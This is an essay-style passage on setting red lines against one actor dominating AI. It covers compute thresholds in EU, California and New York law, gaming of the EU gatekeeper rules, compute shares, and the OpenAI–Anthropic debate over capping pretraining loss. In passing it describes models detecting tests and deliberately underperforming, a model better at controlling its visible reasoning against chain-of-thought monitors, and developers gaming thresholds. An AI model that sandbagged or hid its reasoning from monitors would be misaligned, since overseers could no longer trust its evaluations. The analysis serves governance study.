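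New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, complaining that it lacked specificity, and in March 2026 signed amendments that bring it close to California's law. The first version applied only to models that had cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended version instead uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

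The text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains one provision that bears on who holds power, which requires a privately held large developer to tell the state who owns 5 percent or more of it. Large developers in both states must also send officials regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Those summaries could reveal that a company was keeping its strongest system for itself, but both laws exempt them from public-records requests. One office in each state might therefore learn something worrying that the other holders never hear about.

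Proposed treaties are much stricter, because they would forbid runs above the line. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2025 that states ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's line. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when governments should relax a cap of this kind. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development, and expects the cap to rise in steps. Finke assumes pessimistically that signatories could not shut down one another's data centres. On that assumption, a state that broke the cap would mainly damage its reputation, which is unlikely to deter a state that expects to dominate the others.

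Some proposals also draw a line based on the speed of a computing cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. At half that speed, such a cluster would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two days. Inspectors who waited for a training run to pass that total would usually arrive after it had finished, so they would have to watch the cluster itself.

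### How the measure loses its meaning

Developers can get more capability from a given amount of compute every year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace continued, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would need about 9 × 10²³ by December 2026, which is under the proposed treaty cap of 10²⁴.

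Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the line whenever somebody reaches the same broad performance with less compute. This would work for discoveries that become public, but an actor seeking dominance would keep its best methods secret, and the experts would see only a company training models of ordinary size. The Commission's rules make this secrecy easier because they don't count compute used in experiments that improve a model only through what the researchers learn from them. A company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to find a better way to train and report only the smaller run that followed.

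The simple formula also covers only the first stage of training. Afterwards, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. California and New York both count this compute in their totals. The Commission also counts the compute a developer uses to generate private training data. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. These rules make the total more complete but harder to estimate from outside. A model may also pass the line gradually, months after its release, with no big new run for anyone to notice.

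The rules are looser when a company further trains another developer's model. In the EU, a company that modifies such a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it adds more than a third of the original compute. It could therefore add almost 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ without taking on those duties, even though that is nearly twice the amount that would bring a new model under the systemic-risk rules.

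Lines on training compute leave a larger gap for the five holders because they don't count compute spent after training. Many systems do better on hard problems if they can work on them for longer, and a company with more chips can run more copies at once. Suppose two holders have the same model, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but one has ten times as many chips to run it on. That holder could use ten times as many copies to design weapons or look for flaws in other people's software, yet both holders would fall on the same side of any line on training compute.

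Developers can also pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one by training the small model on the large one's answers, which is called distillation. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the large model. It also leaves out compute used to generate publicly available training data, because nobody could reliably tell such data from the rest of the internet. *New York's RAISE Act* (National Law Review, 2026) listed a clause on distilled models in New York's law, but the amendment signed that March has none.

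Developers can sometimes stay under a computing threshold by splitting up the work. If a developer trains two models with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and merges them, the Commission adds the two, and the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is over the line. If the developer keeps them as separate specialists that pass work to each other, each stays below it. Spreading one run over several data centres leaves the total unchanged, but it could get around a limit on the size of any single cluster.

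All of this lets capable models stay under a fixed line, while the growth in ordinary training pushes more models over it. The Act also has a lower line, 10²³ FLOP, for classing a model as general-purpose at all. By July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above that line and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission had first proposed 10²², as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records, and raised it tenfold after deciding that its smallest examples were research models the law was not really meant for.

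Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) counts more than 30 models past the 10²⁵ line in May 2026, though the figure is second-hand and the site itself labels the evidence weak. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the line within months. A tripwire that dozens of models cross would give the other holders very little information about which developer was pulling ahead.

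The Commission can change this number without new legislation, and the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A threshold of 10²⁶ was proposed in one submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update. California's legislators, by contrast, removed the state attorney general's power to adjust who the state's law covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis. From January 2027 a state department will recommend changes every year, but only the legislature can make them.

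Raising the line to 10²⁶ would not help for long. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for the top models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, which is about 4.5-fold a year, or tenfold every eighteen months. If developers generally kept up that pace, as many models would cross the new line in eighteen months as cross the old one now.

It isn't clear whether the number should go up or down over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch models that can do a certain amount of damage, but growth in training runs is a reason to raise it if the aim is to catch only the few most advanced models. Resisting dominance is closer to the second aim, because dominance depends on how far one holder is ahead of the others. The five could instead draw a relative line, such as a training run ten times larger than any rival's, which would not need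 updating as everyone's runs grew. It would still miss secret algorithms and compute spent at run time. A measure of the finished model, such as its pretraining loss (how badly it predicts unseen text), would avoid some of these problems. A line based on share of all AI computing power would cover run time as well as training.

### What happened when the EU counted users and turnover

The EU's Digital Markets Act is a useful test of how companies behave when a few numbers decide whether they have become too powerful. It applies to "gatekeepers", the online platforms that other businesses can hardly avoid. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes all of these tests:

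- turnover of at least €7.5 billion a year in the EU for three years, or a market value averaging at least €75 billion in the last year, and the same service in at least three member states
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for that service
- user numbers that high in each of the last three years

None of these thresholds is a market share, so the Commission avoids long arguments about where one market ends and another begins. The user threshold still measures reach, since 45 million is about a tenth of the EU's population. A company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and can then try to rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper. The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds, much as it can with AI models. Gatekeepers must open up their services to competitors in various ways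 or face fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

Apple argued that Safari was three web browsers, one each for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, and that only the iPhone's had enough users. The Commission replied that all three did the same job and that Apple's own marketing described them as the same Safari on different devices. In September 2023 it designated Safari as a single service. The drafters had expected this kind of argument, and the Act forbids companies to split up a service to stay below the thresholds.

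ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accepted that it met the numerical thresholds but argued that they meant little in its case, because its market value came mostly from its business in China and TikTok was a newcomer challenging Meta and Google. The EU's General Court dismissed its challenge in July 2024. The judges thought that ByteDance's high global value showed it had the money to support TikTok, and that TikTok had already grown well beyond being a newcomer. The lawsuit had not postponed ByteDance's duties as a gatekeeper, which had begun that March.

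The iPad's operating system, iPadOS, had too few ordinary users to meet the threshold. The Commission investigated anyway and designated it in April 2024, almost eight months after opening the case. iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users, and its number of ordinary users was close to the threshold and likely to increase. The Commission had also used its discretion in February 2024 to decide that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's search engine Bing were not gateways, even though both met the numerical thresholds.

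These cases are fairly encouraging about whether gaming a threshold can be prevented. Apple's attempt to divide Safari failed because one authority could decide what counted as a single service, and ByteDance could not gain time by suing. Five AI holders have no such authority above them. If the sixth spread its chips among subsidiaries, partners and a friendly government's data centres, the five would have to agree that all of them belonged to one holder. They would do better to write a rule against splitting before anyone has something to split. Eight months is also a long time to decide a borderline case when the holder's share is rising by two points a month.

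### Who owns AI compute

Public estimates of who has AI computing power are still rough. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on 500 large AI computing systems. They found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, with governments and universities owning most of the rest. About 75 percent of the performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The largest system, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had 200,000 chips.

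These figures are from early 2025, and the list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. That is enough to show that the United States was far ahead, but not whether a particular company had 20 or 25 percent of the world's AI compute.

The American figure shows why a line has to specify who counts as a holder. If a whole country counts as one holder, the United States had passed any plausible line before anyone proposed one, and a tripwire at 25 percent would either go off immediately or exempt the strongest party. If each company counts separately, several American companies could each stay under the line while their government was able to commandeer them all. The five would probably need one line for companies and another for states, with a rule for when a government's control of a company makes them a single holder.

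Inspectors also have to decide whether to count a chip towards its owner or its user. A cloud company may own a huge number of chips and rent most of them to its competitors. The competitors normally use those chips, but the owner might be able to cut them off in a crisis. For a line meant to warn of dominance, it seems safer to count a chip towards whoever could take control of it at short notice.

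Even a perfect count of the sixth holder's chips would not give its share, because the share also depends on how many everyone else has. If its true share were 25 percent and the inspectors' estimate of the world total could be wrong by 20 percent in either direction, they might report anything from 21 to 31 percent. If the country most likely to hide its chips did so, it would also make everyone else's share harder to measure. A holder could also cross the line without buying anything if a rival closed its data centres.

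### What share would signal dominance

Competition law already has thresholds for market share. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1991 that a share of 50 percent is normally enough to show that a company is dominant, and German law presumes dominance at 40 percent. In a 1945 American case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 percent was doubtful and that 33 percent certainly was not. A coalition that has to do its own enforcing needs a lower threshold, because judges use these figures for companies that remain subject to the courts however large they grow.

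How much lower depends on what the coalition could still do at that point. Suppose a response works only if the responders together have more compute than the sixth holder, three of the other five can be relied on, and the five always divide the remaining compute equally. As before, the sixth holder starts with a sixth of the total and gains two percentage points a month.

| Sixth holder's share | Each other holder's share | Any three others together | Months since the rise began |
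|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 15% | 45% | about 4 |
| 30% | 14% | 42% | about 7 |
| 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | about 10 |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | about 17 |

Three of the other holders can together outweigh the sixth until its share reaches 37.5 percent. At 50 percent, all five together only equal it, so a line borrowed from European competition law would bring the coalition together just as it lost its advantage. Power depends on much besides chips, including algorithms, armies and money, so 37.5 percent is only a rough guide, but the line clearly has to come well before the sixth holder has half.

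It also has to allow for delay. If inspectors count chips every January and publish in March, a holder that starts its rise just after one inspection will have about 45 percent by the time the next results come out. If they instead counted every three months and published within a month, a holder that passed 25 percent the day after a count would have about 33 percent when the others heard, which would leave them a couple of months to act. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a holder could build a whole site between two yearly inspections.

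None of the laws and treaty proposals described here uses a share of AI compute as the trigger for joint action. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an older example of a limit on relative strength. It fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, but it did not commit the others to any particular response if one of them built too many ships. Members of Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would respond jointly, by refusing to export advanced chips to any state without a certified system for regulating AI. But a state with a certified system could keep buying chips however large its share of AI compute became.

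## Lines drawn on what models can do

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, yet they would fall below the compute threshold in California's and New York's laws. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, adds that Anthropic has been asking since June for the legal threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run. A red line based on what models can do would apply to such a developer however little compute it used.

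### How a company threshold works

The capability thresholds in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies follow the pattern of Karnofsky's if-then commitments. Each starts with a written description of an ability, such as helping someone without specialist training to make a biological weapon. The company can't let volunteers try to make one, so it tests a proxy, perhaps whether the model can answer an expert's questions about laboratory work. Safeguards take time to build, so the company sets the pass mark low or allows for progress between tests, to get a warning before the model has the full ability. Finally, it names the safeguard it must have in place, such as stronger protection against theft of the model.

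Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a current example. That ability could also help one actor leave the others behind. No test can measure it directly, because the speed-up depends on how the whole company works. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI itself performs, which could serve as a stand-in. But a company whose AI did most of the work might still progress no faster if it was short of chips for experiments. The policy's wording provides the early-warning margin, because either an observed or an expected speed-up is enough to meet the threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on expectation alone.

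A model may also score below its real ability because the testers failed to elicit it or because the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) mainly criticizes these policies for governing only what each company does with its own models. The companies have promised to halt work on a model or withhold it if the required safeguards are missing, and they have named who decides. But they have not worked out what other companies, cloud providers or governments would do after a line is crossed. Anthropic has noted that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. Under such a rule, a crossing by the sixth holder would release the other five from their own restraints, which might help them keep up, but they would be racing it separately instead of responding together.

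Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and government agencies would file their plans in advance, including what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The filings would help each participant predict what the others would do. But Mengesha would let the authority restrict access to the filings, and a participant that wanted to rely on its partners would need to see at least those partners' plans.

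### Measuring how well a model predicts

The more thresholds a company sets, the more tests there are to dispute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies rely much more on pretraining loss, a single number that measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

To calculate it, a developer shows the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

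loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the average loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. That is about the same uncertainty as in a guess among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave all three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have an average loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

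OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a held-out part of its own computer code. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the losses fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimate that the losses fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster.

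### Pachocki's common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) thinks that most of the many techniques developers use harness an intelligence that comes from something much simpler, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, then a falling loss is a sign that some are coming, even if nobody knows what they will be. That would answer Al Ramiah and colleagues' objection that nobody can test for a danger nobody has thought of.

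Loss can also stay informative after models get nearly everything right on ordinary tests, because it can keep falling. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they could stop training before a stage that may itself be risky.

In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking models' behaviour to work less well, and models to notice more often that they are being tested. So he wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. This might be a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the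 reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

OpenAI was close to that range in November, when it had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. At the pace of improvement since early 2026, its models would reach a loss of 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier pace, reaching 0.70 would have taken almost a year and a half.

The range also contains a possible focal point. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.693 is a perplexity of 2, which would be as easy to remember as 10²⁵. Pachocki did not propose this or any other number as the first limit.

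Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that these limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also argue that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid being left behind, and point to OpenAI's costly pause in training that September.

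Their essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies were keeping to it, or what would happen to one that broke it. OpenAI has so far proposed a trigger variable but no line, announcement or response. The condition for lifting the limit is nearly as vague, because a company that wanted to continue could argue that its latest monitoring tool was the successor Pachocki had in mind. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still favour a cap on loss, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a modest rule could become a baseline for companies to improve on.

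### Can two companies compare their losses?

Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, while OpenAI's newest are above 0.7. Each company tests its models on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, and the gap does not mean that Anthropic is far ahead.

Part of the difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single token, so its loss is 1.39. The other divides it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its average loss is 0.69. The second looks much better, even though both predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a limit on loss per token first.

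Dividing the total loss by something both companies count in the same way, such as characters, makes their losses comparable, and several OpenAI employees quickly replied that this adjustment was not hard. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could also easily put together a shared test set, though someone would still have to decide what goes into it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI admits to using rather little held-out text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of how the company measured it.

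Even with a fair comparison, no one would know what a given loss means. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki acknowledges in his essay that the measure is detached from tests that developers can act on. This may matter less than it sounds for the five holders, because they mainly need a signal that all of them accept. They accept one more easily if they believe it marks something dangerous.

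### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December and published Anthropic's model losses in return for OpenAI's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

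| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but one with a high loss may be very capable too. A safety limit needs an upper bound to ensure that no model it permits is too capable.

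The relation between loss and capability has not been steady even at one company. According to 机器之心, METR observed that OpenAI's scores on the index did not speed up in 2026 by nearly as much as its losses did. The holders therefore could not draw the line at the loss that matched a given ability in 2025 and expect it to mark the same ability a year later.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. AI companies usually want their models to look good on tests, but a cap would give them a reason to want a bad result. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, and employees don't depend on it. A developer could change how it slows the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, or use a method that doesn't train the model to predict the next token. This need not be deliberate cheating, since a company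 choosing between two equally good methods would have a reason to prefer the one with the worse loss.

Such manipulation is easy because a few terrible predictions can dominate the average loss. Suppose a model would have a loss of 0.69, but its developer trains it to give the right token a probability of one in a million in one case in a hundred. Each of those cases has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average to 0.82. The model now looks weaker than any of OpenAI's newest models, though it may be just as useful. In the extreme case that Larsen and colleagues describe, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does appear in text.

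An auditor would notice a missing Z. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to train the model a little further to bring out anything its developer had suppressed. They are less sure about cases where nobody could say what counts as gaming, such as when a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game than loss. Kaplan disagrees about the capability index, because a company could lower its score only by making its product worse or lying about the result.

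Kaplan's remaining objection is that capping only pretraining might make AI more dangerous. Companies would put smaller pretrained models through much heavier reinforcement learning, and might even slip ordinary text prediction into that later stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, heavy training amplifies the bad behaviour. Anthropic has found evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

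As further evidence, Kaplan published the results of automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four models that Anthropic put through later training at about the same time. Lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretraining, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Four models is a small sample, and Kaplan concedes that the evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which may be the only reason it behaved better.

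Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about which stage of training is harder to supervise. OpenAI has found that models with lower losses can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so chain-of-thought monitors would have less to read. Kaplan accepts this, and reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. But he expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, and thinks unrestrained reinforcement learning is the bigger risk. Neither company has published a direct comparison of the two risks, which would help settle the question more than further loss measurements would.

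### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track other things beside it:

- the finished model's score on a broad index of capabilities
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people are still involved

Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with much the same access as employees, and check the figures on unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having such evaluators. Kaplan also links the measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI.

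Four measures would probably give a more accurate picture of a model's capabilities than loss alone, but they would be harder to use as a signal because the parties that would respond need a rule for combining them. Suppose each measure has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real crossing, and the errors are independent. If a crossing on any one measure is enough to start the response, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19 percent. If all four must agree, they will detect a real crossing only about 41 percent of the time, and an actor seeking dominance could prevent the response by manipulating just one of them.

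A developer also knows the loss before reinforcement learning begins, but learns the index score only once the model is finished. By then the model can already do whatever the line was meant to guard against. It might make sense to send in inspectors when the loss is low, then use their tests of the finished model to decide whether anyone has crossed the line. The holders would then have one public number to act on and some advance warning.

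### How much a cap on loss would slow progress

Kaplan's figures show that models can improve a great deal at the same loss, but not how fast they usually do. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate this from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the pretrained models' losses in a way that did not depend on how each model splits text into tokens, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and release date.

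According to the formula, a model will score 6.9 points higher on the capability index than one with the same loss released a year earlier. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of that progress (plausible range 35 to 75 percent) would have continued with no improvement in loss. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Measuring loss on code, web pages or other text made little difference.

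Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so easily. The leading companies' closed models may behave differently, and the sample has only 19 models. Using only one company's models could change the estimate noticeably, though 52 percent stayed within the margin of error. The developers of the sampled models were also free to improve their pretraining. Under a cap, the people and chips used for pretraining would go into later training, so progress at a fixed loss might speed up. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models could already become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone.

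They also give a company seeking dominance more to gain from defecting the longer the others comply. A cap stops companies from training a better model but not from learning how to train one, so unused discoveries accumulate, and a company that broke the cap could use them all at once. The sixth holder in the example gained two percentage points of computing power a month, which gave the others time to react. But after a year under a loss cap, a holder might gain most of a year's missed progress from a single training run, and a thief who had stolen the methods could do the same.

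Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on better pretraining methods as well. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman goes further, calling restrictions on overly capable models a fundamentally bad way to slow AI and preferring caps on compute and delays before companies use new models. Delays can also let progress accumulate, since the finished model is waiting to be used. But inspectors may find it easier to tell whether a company has started using a model than whether its researchers have had a good idea.

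### Red lines for AI that does AI research

All these proposals partly concern AI that takes over AI research, because that could speed up everything else. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers were split on whether regulators should set red lines, though almost all favoured making companies more transparent.

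The sample is small and not very representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR saw in OpenAI's losses, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

Their descriptions of the path ahead help explain why a line is hard to place. Seventeen described something like a gradual progression, in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle by itself. Four suggested tracking this progression by the length of the tasks AI can complete, from an hour or two of programming at the time to research projects of more than 40 hours. A line at 40 hours would be easy to state, and companies could test for it.

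But the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tends to match the danger, which is that AI development escapes human control or falls under the control of very few people. A model might complete a 40-hour project while people still choose every project and check every result. Another might manage only 20 hours at a time, yet thousands of copies of it could together direct most of a company's research. Field and colleagues quote an older red line, from a statement by scientists in Beijing, that no AI system should improve itself "without explicit human approval". That line matches the danger more closely, but a company could satisfy it by having a manager approve a hundred changes a day without understanding any of them.

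Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to reserve more and more of their best research systems for internal use. They thought a company would not want to give such a tool to its competitors, and that it might make more money by using its scarce chips for research than for serving customers. Others expected the need for revenue to push companies towards release, and one predicted that if a company kept such a system to itself, "the FBI would raid them". The researchers most often raised concerns about concentration of power and progress out of public view.

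### Danger from the model or from its owner

A capability score is the same no matter who controls the model. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One sells access to anyone, including its rivals, while the other reserves its model for the chief executive and a dozen loyal employees. Both models fall on the same side of any line defined by loss, test scores or task length, although only the second company has an advantage it could use against everyone else.

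A line on capability can still help the holders judge the risk of dominance. Forethought argued that a ruler needs the cooperation of many people until AI can replace them. Testing whether AI can do research, run cyber operations or command robots without human help therefore shows roughly when a small group could seize power without that cooperation. The holders might tighten inspections at that point, but the test does not show that anyone is attempting a seizure.

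One way to learn who is pulling ahead is to measure the gap between the best model an actor uses internally and the best model others can obtain. Anthropic's figures give an idea of the gap's usual size. In November 2026, its strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. The gap of 6.9 points is nearly three-quarters of the improvement from Fable 5, released in June, to Fable 5.2. OpenAI also had an unreleased model with a lower loss than its best public one. Companies need time to test a model before they release it, so a gap of this kind is not evidence of a plot. A line would have to be set at a gap that is larger, or lasts much longer, than normal testing would produce.

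Amodei's waiting period would stop a company from immediately using a new model to widen its lead in research. As described, though, it covers only research on AI capabilities, so an executive could use the model during that period to plan a cyberattack or a political campaign. To rule that out, the outside evaluators would have to see who was using the strongest internal model and for what, in addition to its test results.

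## Who measures, and who announces that the line has been crossed

External evaluators working inside a company may be the first outsiders to see that a few executives are keeping its strongest model for themselves. Other actors still can't respond together until each has heard about it and knows that the rest have too. Even a precisely defined red line doesn't create this common knowledge by itself.

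Suppose the holders put the line at 30 percent of the world's AI computing power, and five of them separately estimate the sixth's share, each with an error of up to 2 points either way. A holder that estimates 31 percent knows only that the true share is between 29 and 33, so another holder's estimate could be as low as 27. A holder with an estimate of 27 would have to allow that a third holder's could be 23. The first holder knows that nobody's estimate is that low, but it can't rule out that a partner whose help it needs is worried that someone's is.

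No reading is high enough to make it common knowledge that the share is above 30. To be certain that the share is above 30, a holder must read more than 32. To be certain that the other four are also certain, it must read more than 36. Common knowledge requires every further layer of certainty about the others, and each layer adds 4 points. The fifth layer requires a reading above 48, and at a share of 48 the five holders together would barely outweigh the sixth.

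The five may have plenty of evidence throughout. If the true share is 31 and every error within the range is equally likely, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least three of them measure the share at above 30, and three are enough for a response to succeed.

### The electronic mail game

Exchanging private messages doesn't fully solve the problem. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein imagined two players who must each decide whether to act. Usually there is nothing to act against, and only the first player can tell whether there is. If there is, her computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, which confirms it. Her computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance, say 1 percent, of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer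 has sent.

Suppose that acting together when there is a real threat gains each player 4, and that acting alone loses 6, as in the holders' embargo. The players can then reason as follows:

1. If the second player's computer has sent nothing, there is probably no threat, so he waits.
2. If the first player's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message or the reply got lost. The message is slightly the likelier of the two, at 50.25 percent, because the reply could get lost only if the message had arrived. If the message got lost, the second player is waiting. Acting would lose her about 1 on average, so she waits too.
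3. If the second player's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, he makes the same calculation about her, and he waits.

The argument repeats for every further message, so neither player ever acts. With a 1 percent loss rate, about 100 messages go out on average before one is lost, and by then both players know that the threat is real. Rubinstein himself found it hard to imagine that someone who saw the number 17 on the screen would still wait. Real officials would probably stop worrying after a few confirmations. Even so, the game shows that a long chain of private assurances differs from one announcement that everybody hears.

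### Why better measurement is not enough

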